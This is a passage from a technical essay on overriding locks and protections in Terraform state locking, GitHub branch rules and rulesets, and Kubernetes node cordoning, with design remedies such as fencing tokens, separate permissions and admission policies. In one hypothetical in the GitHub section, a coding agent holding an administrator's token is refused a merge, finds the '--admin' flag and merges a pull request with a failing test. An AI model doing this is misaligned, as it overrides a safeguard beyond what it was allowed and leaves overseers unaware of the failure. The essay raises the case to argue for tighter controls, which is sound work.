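Terraform's locks could be given an expiry time so that the operator would not have to make this decision. With a 30-minute lease, run A's lock would have expired at 10:30, and run B could have started without a force-unlock. But run A would still have resumed at 10:50 and overwritten run B's work. A lease automates the guess that the holder is dead without making it more reliable. A longer lease cuts off fewer slow runs but makes everyone wait longer after a real crash.

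With fencing tokens, nobody has to guess whether a lock's holder is dead. In Kleppmann's example, client 1 gets a lease with token 33 and freezes. The lease expires, and client 2 gets a new one with token 34. Client 2 sends its write with token 34, and the storage records the number. When client 1 resumes and sends a write with token 33, the storage rejects it because it has already processed a write with a higher token.

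In the Terraform example, run A would have token 33 and run B token 34, and S3 would have to compare the numbers before accepting a save. Terraform's lock IDs can't serve as tokens because they are random, so comparing two of them doesn't show which lock came later. The serial does rise, but it counts changes to the state rather than grants of the lock, so both runs reached 42.

The storage also has to receive the new token early enough. If run A resumed after run B had read the state but before it had saved, the highest number the storage had received in a write might still be 33. It would accept run A's save, and run B would then overwrite it with a copy based on the older state. Kleppmann advises enforcing tokens on every access to the resource. If run B's read also included the number 34, the storage would reject run A from then on.

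### Sanfilippo's objections

Kleppmann wrote his essay as a critique of Redlock, a locking algorithm built on the Redis data store. A client requests a lock from several independent Redis servers, usually five, and gets it if a majority grant the request. Redlock's locks expire, and each has a random identifier instead of a number that increases with each new lock. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created both Redis and Redlock, replied the next day under his pen name, antirez (2016).

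He found it odd to assume that the resource can check tokens. A store that can reject every out-of-date write already has a way to handle competing writers, so it may not need a strong lock. In his view, locks are most useful when nothing else controls the resource. People also use them for work that no store can reject afterwards, such as moving physical objects or calling another company's service.

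He argued that a random token is enough if the resource can make comparisons. The client writes its token into the resource before starting work and saves its changes only if the same token is still there. This doesn't require a service that issues numbers in order.

Terraform's Azure backend works much like this. The lease ID is random, and Azure only checks whether it matches the current lease. His point about outside services also applies to Terraform. Suppose run A still had to delete an old server when it resumed at 10:50. It would send the deletion to Amazon before saving the state, and Amazon would carry it out because its server management service doesn't check Terraform's lock. A fencing token on the state file would protect Terraform's record of the infrastructure but wouldn't prevent changes to the infrastructure itself.

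His claim that a store with such a check may not need a strong lock is less convincing for Terraform. Without a lock, two runs could both spend half an hour changing cloud resources before the store rejected one of their saves, and the team would then have to undo the conflicting changes. The lock is meant to prevent such conflicts, while the check limits the damage if the lock fails.

The two men also disagreed about clocks. Kleppmann showed that if the clock on one Redis server jumps forward, the server can drop a lock too early, and two clients can then hold it at once. antirez replied that the servers only need to measure durations at roughly the same rate, for example five seconds to within 10 percent, and that careful administrators can avoid sudden jumps. He did agree that Redis should switch to a type of clock that isn't affected when administrators change the time.

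Kleppmann had also described a client that freezes while the servers' replies are on their way and then wrongly believes it has the lock. Redlock guards against this by having the client check the time again after collecting the replies. A freeze after that check remains dangerous, as antirez acknowledged, though he regarded this as a problem for every lock that expires. The freeze in Run A happened at this later stage, after the client had acquired the lock.

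Kleppmann stood by his conclusions. In *The Redlock Algorithm*, a later summary of the debate, antirez writes that both sides agree that fencing tokens give stronger guarantees when the resource supports them.

In his reply, Sanfilippo also called a distributed lock that never releases itself "basically useless", because one crash can block the resource forever. Terraform's locks are of this kind, and they are usable only because somebody can clear them by hand. Their safety therefore depends on how carefully that person checks before doing so.

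### Cutting off the old holder

*Cluster fencing* has a similar name to the fencing token but acts on the lock holder instead of the storage. Clusters use it when a backup has to take over from a main server that no longer responds. Before the backup starts, the system cuts the old server's power or blocks its access to the shared storage. The old server then can't write, even if it was only slow and not dead.

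In *asynchronous replication with failover*, aphyr describes a failure in Redis Sentinel that shows why this is needed. Sentinel monitors Redis servers and promotes a backup when necessary. A network fault separates the main server from most of the others. Sentinel promotes a backup, but some clients can still reach the old server and keep writing to it. When the network recovers, Sentinel demotes the old server and replaces its data with the new server's copy, so everything clients wrote to the old server during the fault is lost.

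An operator can do the same for Terraform by hand. At 10:40, the operator would find the machine behind run A, shut it down permanently, confirm with the cloud provider that it was gone, and only then use force-unlock. Run A could not then have resumed at 10:50. This also protects the servers and databases, since a machine that is switched off can't send deletion requests or save a state file. The drawback is that if run A was only slow, the operator has interrupted a half-finished change and has to work out which parts were applied.

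If nobody can reach the machine, the operator can try to revoke its credentials, much as the supervisor at the packing plant blocked the mechanic's badge. Waiting for the credentials to expire may take too long. When Terraform uses a temporary AWS role, HashiCorp allows them to last between 15 minutes and 12 hours, and Terraform renews them automatically.

### One permission for release and override

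Force-unlock and normal release delete the same file, so they need the same permission. For lock files on S3, HashiCorp says any account running Terraform must have permission to read, write and delete the `.tflock` file. The account needs the delete permission to remove its own locks, but Amazon's permission covers the file regardless of who created it, so the account can also delete someone else's lock. The older DynamoDB method has the same problem because it requires permission to delete items from the lock table.

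For a configuration with a single state file, HashiCorp doesn't list permission to delete that file, because Terraform never deletes it. An account with only the listed permissions therefore can't delete the state, but it can clear any lock on it and then overwrite it. If a team keeps several states for one configuration, the account also needs permission to delete the additional state files.

The account can also clear a lock without Terraform by deleting the lock file with Amazon's own tools, which bypasses both the ID check and the confirmation. The storage therefore can't enforce HashiCorp's advice that people unlock only their own locks. Amazon's access log may not help much afterwards, because it shows both an override and a normal release as the deletion of the same file.

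Unlike supervised removal, the S3 arrangement puts no one in charge of removing the lock. In the factory, an operator waiting for the conveyor has to go to a supervisor. With Terraform on S3, whoever is waiting for the lock, including an AI agent set up to apply changes, already has everything needed to remove it.

### Hosted services with a separate permission

Some services that run Terraform for their customers do separate the two. HashiCorp's service, HCP Terraform (formerly Terraform Cloud), organizes work into *workspaces*, each with its own state, settings and run history. HashiCorp's *How to unlock a workspace locked by a run* explains that a workspace can stay locked after a run fails or somebody cancels it. A person with permission to manage the workspace's settings can then force-unlock it from its locking page. According to *Failed to unlock state*, a support page from HashiCorp's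 parent company, IBM, the command-line tool can't do this, so users have to go through the website or the API.

In Terraform Enterprise, the version customers install themselves, force-unlocking a workspace requires admin permission on it, while ordinary locking and unlocking requires only the narrower "lock/unlock" permission, according to HashiCorp's *Workspaces API reference*. Only admins can force-unlock in the hosted version too, according to HashiCorp's support article *TFC API call not Working Workspace Lock API*.

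In HashiCorp's *Workspace permissions*, the Write role is for people who make most routine changes. They can apply runs, write to the state, and lock and unlock the workspace, but they can't force-unlock someone else's lock because they aren't admins. A team could give an automated runner or an agent the Write role and reserve force-unlocking for a few people, which the S3 permissions alone don't allow.

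However, the admin role also lets its members delete the workspace and change other teams' access, and HashiCorp doesn't let customers put admin-only permissions into a custom role. A company that wants its night-shift engineer to clear stale locks has to give that engineer all the other admin powers too, and each person it makes an admin for this reason weakens the separation.

According to *When to Force Unlock*, Forgecroft, a smaller service, records each forced unlock as a separate run with its own ID and looks up the most recent failed or timed-out run for context. It blocks a second forced unlock while one is under way and marks any other run in progress in the workspace as timed out. The new status makes the history easier to follow but may not stop the process itself, so an operator would still have to check the machine.

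Requiring a separate permission to force-unlock protects a lock from an agent only if the agent lacks that permission. A listing on Glama, a directory of tools for AI agents, describes a tool that force-unlocks a workspace "even if locked by another user". The tool requires admin privileges and, according to its notes, should be used with caution, typically when the lock holder is unavailable. An agent that connects with an admin's access token has those privileges, so it can clear the lock in a single call, and it is the one that decides whether the holder is really unavailable.

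## GitHub: administrators who can bypass branch rules

A person who overrides a GitHub branch rule is usually making a change the rule forbids, because the rule, unlike a Terraform lock, isn't left over from a crashed run.

A GitHub *repository* holds a project's files and their history. Developers work on *branches*, which are parallel versions of the files. One branch, usually named `main`, holds the official version, and many companies automatically deploy any change made to it. To change `main`, a developer normally saves edits as *commits* on a separate branch and opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge those commits into `main`. Colleagues can read the changes before anyone merges them. Without further rules, though, anyone with write access can skip the pull request and *push* (upload) commits straight to `main`.

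### What branch protection blocks

An administrator can write a branch protection rule for a single branch or for every branch whose name matches a pattern. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a rule by default prevents anyone from deleting the branch or *force-pushing* to it. A force-push replaces the branch's history and can erase commits that colleagues have built on. The administrator can turn on other restrictions as needed.

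With *required reviews*, a pull request needs a set number of approvals from people with write access. An approval still counts after the author adds more commits, unless an administrator has turned on one of two settings. One makes GitHub dismiss outdated approvals, and the other requires approval of the latest changes from someone other than the person who pushed them. Without either, an author can get approval for a harmless edit and then add something else.

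*Required status checks* are results that other programs report on a commit, most often from automated tests. GitHub allows a change if each required check has passed or is marked "skipped" or "neutral". Any person or program with write access can set the state of any check, so a developer could report a failing test as passed. The administrator can prevent this by naming the app that must report the result.

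The administrator can also allow only listed accounts to push to the branch. Those accounts still need a pull request where the rule requires one, and they can't merge while a required check is failing. Administrators can always push, even if they aren't listed.

Another setting makes a branch read-only. A team could use it to enforce a code freeze instead of only asking for one in a chat channel.

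GitHub also has a close equivalent of the forgotten padlock. Suppose a reviewer asks for changes to a pull request and then goes on vacation. The author makes the changes, but the pull request stays blocked because the reviewer isn't there to withdraw the objection. Anyone with write access can then dismiss the review. The US lockout rule would require an employer to verify that the worker was away, try to reach them, and make sure they knew about the removal before they resumed work. GitHub's instructions contain no such steps, and a developer could dismiss a review even when the reviewer is available. Administrators can restrict dismissal to particular people or teams, which helps as long as the person waiting to merge isn't one of them.

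### Administrators are exempt by default

These older "classic" rules don't apply to the repository's administrators unless somebody turns on the "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" setting. If a team requires two reviews but leaves that setting off, administrators can still merge without them.

GitHub has gradually let administrators share this exemption with others. In November 2021, it began letting them name people and teams who could skip the pull request requirement. Its example was an automated process that changes files through GitHub's API (GitHub, 2021).

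In August 2022, GitHub began letting organizations create a custom role with permission to bypass branch protections. Until then, only full administrators could bypass all of them. With the custom role, a night-shift engineer can merge an urgent repair without also getting control of the repository's settings. The no-bypass setting, if enabled, applies to this role too. HashiCorp's hosted Terraform service has no equivalent role.

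Before March 2023, a push that bypassed branch rules gave no sign that it had done so, according to GitHub's *Info messages for bypassing branch protections in Git*. An administrator who meant to push to a test branch and pushed to `main` by mistake would have had no warning. GitHub now lists the bypassed rules in its response to the push, but by the time the administrator reads the list, the commits are already on `main`.

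GitHub fixed the same problem better in its web editor. An administrator who edited a file there used to bypass any protections by default, again without notice. Since April 2023, according to GitHub (2023), the editor has defaulted to creating a new branch. Administrators can still commit directly to the protected branch, but a notice on the page warns them before they commit that this will bypass some of the rules.

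### Rulesets and their bypass lists

GitHub's newer system uses *rulesets*, which *About rulesets* defines as named lists of rules that apply to one repository or to several in an organization. Only one classic rule can apply to a branch at a time, but multiple rulesets can apply together, alongside any classic rule. Where they differ, GitHub enforces the strictest version. If an organization requires one review, a classic rule requires two and the repository's own ruleset requires three, a pull request needs three. Anyone who can read the repository can see its active rulesets, so a developer blocked by a rule can look it up.

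Each ruleset has a *bypass list* of those who may override it. Under GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository*, the list can include:

- repository administrators and the owners of the organization or enterprise
- everyone with the "maintain" or "write" role, or a custom role based on "write"
- teams, except secret ones
- GitHub Apps, which are programs with their own identity on GitHub
- Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating the outside code that a project depends on

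Administrators can therefore bypass a ruleset only if they are on its bypass list, whereas they can bypass classic branch protection by default. But if someone carelessly adds the "write" role to the list, most of the developers the rule was meant to restrain can ignore it.

In May 2026, GitHub made it possible to add individual users to the bypass list for a repository's own rulesets. Previously, administrators who wanted to grant a bypass to one person or service account created a team or role just for that. The change makes it easier to keep a bypass limited to one account, since a team created for one person can gain members later. It also lets an administrator add an agent's service account in a single step.

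#### Bypass modes

Each entry on the list has a mode. With "Always allow", the account can push directly to the branch or merge a pull request that breaks the rules. With "For pull requests only", the account has to open a pull request first, but can then merge it despite the rules. The pull request and the audit log record what changed, but this mode doesn't require a second person, because the same account can open the pull request and merge it with no review and failing tests.

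In September 2025, GitHub added a bypass mode called "Exempt". *New ruleset bypass type* likens a standard bypass to breaking glass, a common term for emergency access that is supposed to be rare, recorded and reviewed. Someone must explicitly choose to bypass the rules, and the choice leaves prominent signs for auditors. An exemption "silently skips enforcement". GitHub recommends it for trusted automation that makes many changes and for large migrations, which teams can then carry out without disabling the rules for everyone.

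Silently exempting a bot can be reasonable. If it pushes 500 routine commits a day and each one counts as a bypass, an auditor will have trouble finding the single bypass by a person. But the exemption covers everything the account does. If someone takes over the bot, or a bug makes it push the wrong files, those pushes also skip the rules silently. GitHub also allows exemptions for roles and teams, so an organization could exempt all its administrators and lose the explicit step for the people most likely to need it.

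### Asking someone else to allow a bypass

GitHub comes closest to supervised removal with *delegated bypass*, in which a contributor asks for permission and designated reviewers decide. It works with *push rulesets*, which can block a push to a private or internal repository based on its files' locations, path lengths, extensions and sizes.

Suppose a developer tries to push a video file that exceeds the size limit. GitHub blocks the push, and the developer submits a request to bypass the limit. According to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization*, everyone on the bypass list receives an email with a link to the request, which expires if no one approves or denies it within seven days. The developer learns the decision by email and can push the file if the request is approved. If it is denied, the developer has to remove the file from the commits before pushing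 them.

As in the factory, the person who is waiting doesn't make the decision. The request also leaves a record of who asked and the outcome. But the lockout rule requires an employer to carry out set checks, while GitHub lets reviewers decide what to check. The reviewers are also on the bypass list, so they can presumably push a restricted file without asking anyone.

A bigger limitation is that delegated bypass for rulesets covers only these file restrictions. Required reviews and tests, which provide most of the protection for `main`, belong to branch rulesets, where an account either has a bypass or doesn't. A developer can therefore formally ask to push an oversized video but has no equivalent request for merging an urgent repair while an unrelated test is failing, and has to find somebody on the bypass list and persuade them informally.

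### One pull request, four accounts

Suppose an online shop has a ruleset for `main` that requires one approval and a passing test run. Its bypass list contains repository administrators, in "Always allow" mode, and a release bot, in "Exempt" mode. A developer opens a pull request that changes the shipping calculation. A colleague approves it, but one test fails because the new code charges for shipping on orders that should ship free.

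A contributor who has write access but isn't on the bypass list can't merge a pull request that fails a required test. The contributor can correct the code, push again and wait for the tests. With the `--auto` option in GitHub's command-line tool, GitHub merges the pull request automatically once it meets the requirements. If the ruleset accepts test results from any source, the contributor could also report the failing test as passed, though the pull request page shows who set each status.

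An administrator can run `gh pr merge --admin` to merge a pull request that does not meet the requirements, according to GitHub's manual page *gh pr merge*. The option also skips the *merge queue*, in which GitHub tests each change together with the ones ahead of it.

Terraform's force-unlock requires the lock's ID, but a GitHub administrator doesn't have to type the pull request's number, because the tool selects the pull request that belongs to the current branch. The optional `--match-head-commit` setting offers some protection against a mix-up by allowing the merge only if the latest commit is the one the administrator specified. This also prevents the administrator from merging a commit that someone added in the meantime. The administrator can write an explanation into the merge commit but doesn't have to. Afterwards, the organization's "Rule Insights" page lists the merge as a bypass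 and shows which rules it broke.

If the release bot, which is exempt from the branch rules, merges the pull request, nobody has to choose to bypass them. The bot may not have checked the test result, because its programmers may have assumed that GitHub would stop a bad merge. In effect, everyone who can give the bot instructions shares its exemption. For example, if the bot merges any pull request that carries a certain label, and developers can add labels, the contributor can get the shipping change into `main` by labeling it.

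Suppose the administrator asks a coding agent to merge the shipping change, and the agent uses the administrator's *token*, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. The agent tries an ordinary merge, and GitHub refuses. The agent then reads the command's built-in help, finds `--admin` and runs the command again with that flag. GitHub allows the merge because it checks only whose token was used.

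The audit record names the administrator, as it generally does when an agent inherits a person's credentials. A bypass, unlike an exemption, requires an explicit choice, but the agent made that choice, and the administrator may never have learned that a test had failed. Changing the administrators' mode to "For pull requests only" wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent was merging a pull request. With the contributor's token, the agent would have had to fix the code or stop.

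### Editing the rule

The shop could take administrators off the bypass list, and GitHub would then refuse `--admin` for this pull request. But administrators could still change the ruleset, as could anyone whose custom role includes the "edit repository rules" permission. They could put themselves back on the list or drop the test requirement. They could also set the ruleset to "Disabled", merge the pull request and then set the ruleset back to "Active". Classic rules have the same weakness, because administrators can turn off the no-bypass setting that restrains them.

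Disabling a ruleset to merge leaves a less obvious trail than an ordinary bypass. GitHub doesn't evaluate a disabled ruleset, so the merge would not appear among the bypasses on the Rule Insights page. The evidence would be in the ruleset's history, which covers changes from the last 180 days. An auditor would have to notice that the ruleset was off for, say, ten minutes and then look up who merged what in that time. Comparing exported copies of the ruleset wouldn't reveal a new name on the bypass list, because GitHub leaves that list out of the export.

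Administrators with a good reason to suspend a rule can use the "Evaluate" status instead, on plans that offer it. GitHub then lets every change through but records which ones would have broken the rule.

An organization can prevent repository administrators from changing the rule by creating it at the organization level. According to GitHub's instructions for managing rulesets, nobody can edit such a ruleset from the repository's settings. Only the organization's owners and people with a specific permission can change it. A repository administrator can't weaken it by adding a more lenient ruleset, because the strictest version applies.

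Rulesets apply to branches by name, so renaming a branch could in principle exempt it from a rule. Before May 2026, only organization or enterprise administrators could rename a branch covered by one of these higher-level rulesets. Repository administrators can now do it too, for example to change `master` to `main`, but only if every higher-level rule that covered the old name also covers the new one. Organizations can turn this ability off.

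With an organization-level ruleset, developers and administrators waiting for a merge have to ask someone else to change the rule. But in a small company, the same person may well own the organization and run the repository. An agent with that person's token could both bypass the rule and change it.

### Counting bypasses

Organizations can measure how often their own staff bypass rulesets. In April 2026, GitHub announced a dashboard that charts successes, failures and bypasses over time and shows which accounts bypass the rules most (*Rule insights dashboard*, 2026). At the organization level, administrators can also see which repositories have the most bypasses and export the data. The announcement gives no bypass rate for GitHub's customers as a whole.

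The count is probably lower than the total number of overrides, because it leaves out merges made while a ruleset was disabled and presumably also changes made by exempt accounts. A high count is also ambiguous. An account with 300 bypasses in a month could belong to an administrator who ignores failing tests, or to a harmless bot that nobody has switched to the exempt mode. Somebody has to open the individual entries to tell which it is.

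### GitHub's limits on its own agent

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent writes code in the background and proposes it in pull requests. It has its own identity, with far fewer powers than an agent that uses an administrator's token. It can't approve or merge a pull request. According to GitHub, it also can't mark its own draft as ready for review, and it can push to only one branch per task, usually a new one whose name begins with `copilot/`.

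The person who gave the agent the task can't provide the required approval either. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says another reviewer has to approve the pull request. Otherwise, a developer could have the agent write a change and then approve it, satisfying alone a rule that normally involves two people. When the agent runs on a schedule or in response to an event, GitHub attributes the work to whoever set up the automation, and that person can't approve it.

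By default, the agent's changes also don't trigger the repository's *workflows*, the automated jobs that run tests or deploy software, until a person with write access has looked at the code and clicked a button. Workflows can have access to passwords and other secrets, so malicious or faulty code could do damage before anyone merged it. The wait also delays the test results. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets repository administrators drop this step and accept the risk.

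Administrators can put GitHub's Copilot agent on a bypass list for rulesets, but not for classic rules. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025), the company added this option because the agent couldn't comply with some rules, and GitHub automatically disabled it in repositories that had them. The example at the time was a rule requiring signed commits, which carry cryptographic proof of who made them. The agent's commits are now signed, but other rules can still block it, such as those that accept commits only from specific authors (GitHub, *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*).

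Being on the bypass list shouldn't let the agent merge its own work, because GitHub restricts the agent directly, not through the repository's rules. But a bypass applies to the whole ruleset. If the rule about authors is in the same ruleset as, for example, a rule about the format of commit messages, the agent can ignore both. Since rules in separate rulesets all apply, an administrator can avoid this by giving the rule about authors its own ruleset and listing the agent only there.

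Copilot code review, a separate feature that comments on pull requests, may also make it easier to meet the requirement for a second reviewer without a second person. In late August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended the feature's automatic reviews to pull requests by bots, including the cloud agent. Five days later, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that administrators could let the feature give approvals that count toward the required number. The option is off by default and still in preview. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and new commits cancel an approval.

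GitHub didn't say in that announcement whether such an approval counts when the cloud agent wrote the code. If it does, Copilot could both write a change and give the only required approval. A person would still have to merge the change, and GitHub expects that person to review the code first, but nobody else would need to read it. Administrators who want two people to look at the agent's work can leave the option off, or limit it to files such as documentation, where a mistake is unlikely to break the product.

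## Kubernetes: reopening a machine that someone else closed

In Kubernetes, an operator reopens a machine the same way whether they or a colleague closed it, so they may override the colleague without realizing it. A GitHub administrator, by contrast, has to choose a dedicated option to bypass a branch rule.

Kubernetes runs programs on physical or virtual machines called *nodes*. A group of nodes managed together is a *cluster*. Programs run on nodes in *pods*, each of which holds one or more containers (a container packages a program with the files it needs). When somebody starts a new pod, the *scheduler* picks a node with enough free capacity. Most programs run as several identical pods on different nodes. If one pod disappears, a program called a *controller* starts a replacement to keep the cluster in the state its users asked for.

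### Cordon, drain and uncordon

The command `kubectl cordon` sets a node's `unschedulable` field to true. According to Kubernetes' *Nodes*, the scheduler then places no new pods on the node, but existing pods keep running. An operator can therefore examine the node without disturbing its work, but cordoning alone isn't enough before a shutdown.

The operator empties the node with `kubectl drain`. As Kubernetes' *kubectl drain* explains, this command also marks the node unschedulable, then *evicts* its pods, asking Kubernetes to shut them down in an orderly way. Nobody should work on the machine until the command finishes. Drain won't remove a pod that has no controller to replace it unless the operator adds `--force`. When the work is done, `kubectl uncordon` sets the field back to false.

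A cordon affects only the scheduler. According to Kubernetes' *Safely Drain a Node*, a user can bypass the scheduler by writing a node's name directly into a pod's settings, and the pod will run on that node even if the node is closed. A pod can also have a *toleration*, a setting that allows it to be scheduled on an unschedulable node. Pods that belong to a DaemonSet, which typically runs a local service on each node, already have this toleration.

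### A lock with no name on it

Terraform's lock record includes a user, a machine and a time, but Kubernetes' `unschedulable` field is only true or false. *kubectl cordon* lists three options specific to the command, which are for doing a trial run, showing help and selecting several nodes at once. None of them lets an operator enter a holder, a reason or an expiry time.

A colleague who lists the nodes sees the status "Ready,SchedulingDisabled" beside the closed one. *Uncordon Node After Maintenance to Make it Schedulable Again*, a support article from the vendor Platform9, shows this status on nodes that stayed closed after maintenance ended, and its remedy is to uncordon them. Nodes still under maintenance would show the same status. If the cluster keeps an audit log, the colleague can look up which account closed the node, but the entry won't give a reason and may name only a shared automation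 account.

Cordoning and uncordoning a node both require permission to change the node's record, so any account that can close a node can reopen one that somebody else closed. Glama's *uncordon_node* describes a tool that lets an AI agent do this. The agent names the node and the cluster's connection settings, and the tool clears the field that marks the node as closed, unless the node is already open.

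The field also doesn't record how many operators have closed a node. If a second operator cordons a closed node for a different reason, the field is already true and doesn't change, so whoever finishes first reopens the node for both. With personal padlocks, a machine stays closed until each worker has removed their own lock.

### A disk repair

Suppose node 7 in a ticket agency's cluster has a failing disk. At 9:00 an engineer drains the node, and at 9:20 the command reports success. The new disk will arrive at 11:00.

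The agency also runs a script that checks for pods waiting because no node has room. When it finds some, it reopens any closed node that reports itself ready. Its author wrote it because colleagues kept forgetting to uncordon nodes. At 10:00 a big sale begins and pods start to queue. Node 7 still reports itself ready despite its disk problem, so the script reopens it, and the scheduler places six pods there.

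At 11:00 the engineer switches the machine off. The six pods stop without an orderly shutdown and lose any temporary files they kept on the node. Kubernetes doesn't replace them immediately, because by default it waits five minutes after marking a node as unreachable before it begins evicting the pods, in case the node comes back. Meanwhile, the website is six pods short during its busiest hour.

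The engineer followed the official procedure, under which a node is safe to power down once drain has succeeded. Node 7 was safe to power down at 9:20. The engineer would have found the problem by listing the node's pods just before switching it off, as a mechanic checks a lockout by trying to start the machine. But the script could still have reopened the node just after the check.

A second engineer could cause the same accident without any script. Suppose this engineer is upgrading the operating system on every node and runs a loop that drains a node, upgrades it and uncordons it. On node 7, drain has almost nothing to evict and succeeds. The upgrade finishes, and the loop reopens the node. This follows the official procedure, which is to uncordon a node after maintenance. Unlike a supervisor who finds a named padlock on a switch, the engineer never learned that there was a lock to remove.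 The loop could avoid this by recording which nodes were already closed and leaving them closed.

### Putting a name on it

The simplest remedy is an *annotation*, a piece of text attached to the node's record. The first engineer could write "closed for disk replacement, ask me before reopening", with a name and a time. This helps a colleague who reads it, but `kubectl uncordon` doesn't check annotations or remove them. After the loop reopened node 7, the annotation would still describe it as closed. *Feedback wanted on node lifecycle use cases* (Hallisey, 2026), a message for the Kubernetes working group on node maintenance, lists annotations among several common approaches that don't provide a complete solution.

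A *taint* gives better protection. It has a key, a value and an effect, and it can keep away every pod that lacks a matching toleration. If the engineer had put a taint with the key `disk-repair` on node 7, the script and the loop would both have cleared the `unschedulable` field, but the taint would have kept new pods off. Several people can each add a taint with a different key, and the node stays closed to ordinary pods until all of them are removed, as with personal padlocks. Anyone who can edit the node can still remove another person's taint, but they have to name it, which makes an accident less likely.

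### Restricting who may reopen a node

Administrators can also separate the right to close a node from the right to reopen it. They do this with a *validating admission policy*, a rule that Kubernetes checks before it saves a change. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* lists the feature as stable since version 1.30. The policy can compare the old record with the new one and look at who sent the request. For updates to nodes, it could contain this expression:

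```
!(has(oldObject.spec.unschedulable) && oldObject.spec.unschedulable)
|| (has(object.spec.unschedulable) && object.spec.unschedulable)
|| "node-supervisors" in request.userInfo.groups
```

Kubernetes accepts the change if any of the three lines is true. The first is true if the node was already open, the second if it will be closed after the change, and the third if the requester belongs to a group named `node-supervisors`. Anyone with the ordinary permission can close a node, but only a supervisor can reopen it. The capacity script and the upgrade loop would both get an error when they tried to reopen node 7.

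The policy would also stop the engineer who closed the node from reopening it. To let holders release their own locks, it could accept a requester whose username matches the holder's name in an annotation. It would have to read that name from the old record, since a requester could otherwise change the name and reopen the node in the same request. It would also have to prevent people from changing the name in one request and reopening the node in a later one.

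Even a well-written policy leaves gaps. An administrator who can edit the policy can switch it off. Kubernetes skips a policy set to ignore failures when one of the conditions that decide whether it applies produces an error, according to the reference for OKD, a distribution of Kubernetes. Somebody could also delete the node's record. When the machine registers again, the new record starts without the mark, and a policy that covers only updates won't apply.

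The comparison of old and new values has failed before. Corgea's *Access Restriction Bypass in kube-apiserver* describes a flaw, catalogued in 2021, in validating webhooks, which have an outside program check each change. Kubernetes could substitute old values for the ones the webhook was supposed to check, so the webhook could approve node changes it should have blocked.

Such a policy controls only who may reopen the node. A supervisor can still reopen it without checking whether the new disk is installed.

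### One program in charge

Another remedy is to let only one maintenance controller close and reopen nodes. People would file requests with it, and it would reopen a node only after every request for that node had ended.

Kubernetes' *KEP-4563* (2024), an enhancement proposal, introduces a similar mechanism for evicting pods, the EvictionRequest, which was first released experimentally in version 1.37. Each person or program that wants a pod gone creates a separate request and can withdraw it later. According to *Lifecycle*, a reference page for the feature, Kubernetes cancels the eviction only if all the requesters withdraw, and it keeps their names on record even then. A factory's group lockbox follows the same principle. Kubernetes has no equivalent for the `unschedulable` field, so a company would have to write its own controller or adopt one.

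The controller would also need to be the only account allowed to reopen nodes, which again requires an admission policy or strict permissions. Otherwise two programs can each work correctly and still undo each other's changes. Hallisey describes a loop in which Kubernetes shuts down a node and evicts a DaemonSet pod, the DaemonSet controller recreates the pod because it has no information about the shutdown, and the eviction starts again.

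### Kubernetes' plans for maintenance

Kubernetes developers have known about the missing information for years. In the mailing-list thread *do we really want to absorb the VM/Infra problem in Core Kubernetes?*, Bannister (2024) wrote that tools had no solid convention for marking a node they were draining, let alone for telling people why. He was discussing Declarative Node Maintenance, a proposal under which an administrator would describe the maintenance a node needed and Kubernetes would carry out the drain.

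The working group closed that proposal in January 2026. *The Future of Declarative Node Maintenance* (Křepinský, 2026) explains that the group couldn't easily settle whether maintenance should apply to one node, a set of nodes or particular devices, or which pods should go first. Existing maintenance tools also differed too much to fit one fixed sequence of stages. The replacement, Specialised Lifecycle Management, is meant to be more general, but its first version won't support node maintenance as the original proposal did.

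In September 2026, Kubernetes (2026) announced a smaller step in version 1.37, which adds five standard *conditions* that people and programs can publish on a node. One, `MaintenanceInProgress`, can carry a reason and a message. The engineer could have set it on node 7, and the capacity script could have been written to check for it. But none of Kubernetes' core components reads the new conditions yet, so setting one doesn't keep pods away or prevent an uncordon. Kubernetes' *Node lifecycle conditions* tells those who set the conditions to agree on ownership by other means.

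Kubernetes' *KEP-5683*, the proposal behind the conditions, explicitly leaves exclusive ownership, locking and handoff out of scope. In its second experimental stage, `kubectl drain` will be able to report its progress by setting `DrainInProgress` and then `Drained`. When this reporting is on, `kubectl uncordon` sets both to false. In the disk example, the colleague's loop would then have reopened node 7 and cleared the engineer's `Drained` notice, but left any `MaintenanceInProgress` notice in place. The new notices can go stale too. If the computer running the drain crashes, `DrainInProgress` stays true until an administrator corrects it.

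The proposal leaves coordination between writers to a separate proposal, KEP-6430, and the Kubernetes project says that longer-term work may require explicit ownership and locking. For now, a cluster's administrators have to provide both themselves.

### Disruption budgets: eviction and deletion

An application's owner can set a *pod disruption budget*, which can block someone else from draining a node. The budget limits how many of the application's pods may be down at once because of voluntary actions such as maintenance. It can't prevent hardware failures, but pods lost that way count against the limit.

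Kubernetes' *Disruptions* gives an example with three nodes, each running one of an application's three pods. The application's disruption budget requires two pods to be available at all times. An administrator drains the first node, and Kubernetes allows the eviction because two pods remain. If the administrator immediately tries to drain the second node, Kubernetes blocks the eviction until a replacement for the first pod is running. Later the cluster runs out of room for another replacement, and the drain waits until somebody adds a node.

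An administrator can bypass the budget by deleting pods directly, because Kubernetes checks the budget for eviction requests but not for direct deletions. `kubectl drain` deletes pods this way when run with the `--disable-eviction` option. Deleting the application's whole deployment also bypasses the budget. In either case, the application's owner gets no request for approval. The owner may also find it harder to work out what happened, because Kubernetes marks evicted pods with the reason for their removal but doesn't do this for pods deleted directly.

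Some of these overrides happen because owners can't express what they want in a budget. If an application has a single pod and its budget requires at least one available pod, nobody can drain its node by eviction. The owner would usually accept Kubernetes starting a second pod elsewhere before stopping the first, and the EvictionRequest is meant to allow this. According to KEP-4563, some administrators now ignore budgets, which can cause unnecessary disruption or data loss.

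Eviction and deletion need different permissions, unlike closing and reopening a node. An administrator can let a maintenance program or an AI agent evict pods but not delete them, and `--disable-eviction` will then fail. The account must also lack permission to edit the budget or delete the deployment. Permission to create EvictionRequests needs the same care, because Kubernetes warns that it implies permission to delete pods.

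## Break-glass accounts and emergency deployment

*Break-glass* access is for rare emergencies, and an organization prepares it in advance for times when its normal controls fail or take too long. By contrast, an administrator who deletes pods to get around a disruption budget uses a permission that is always available. The name refers to a fire alarm behind a pane of glass, which anyone can reach, but using it leaves a visible trace.

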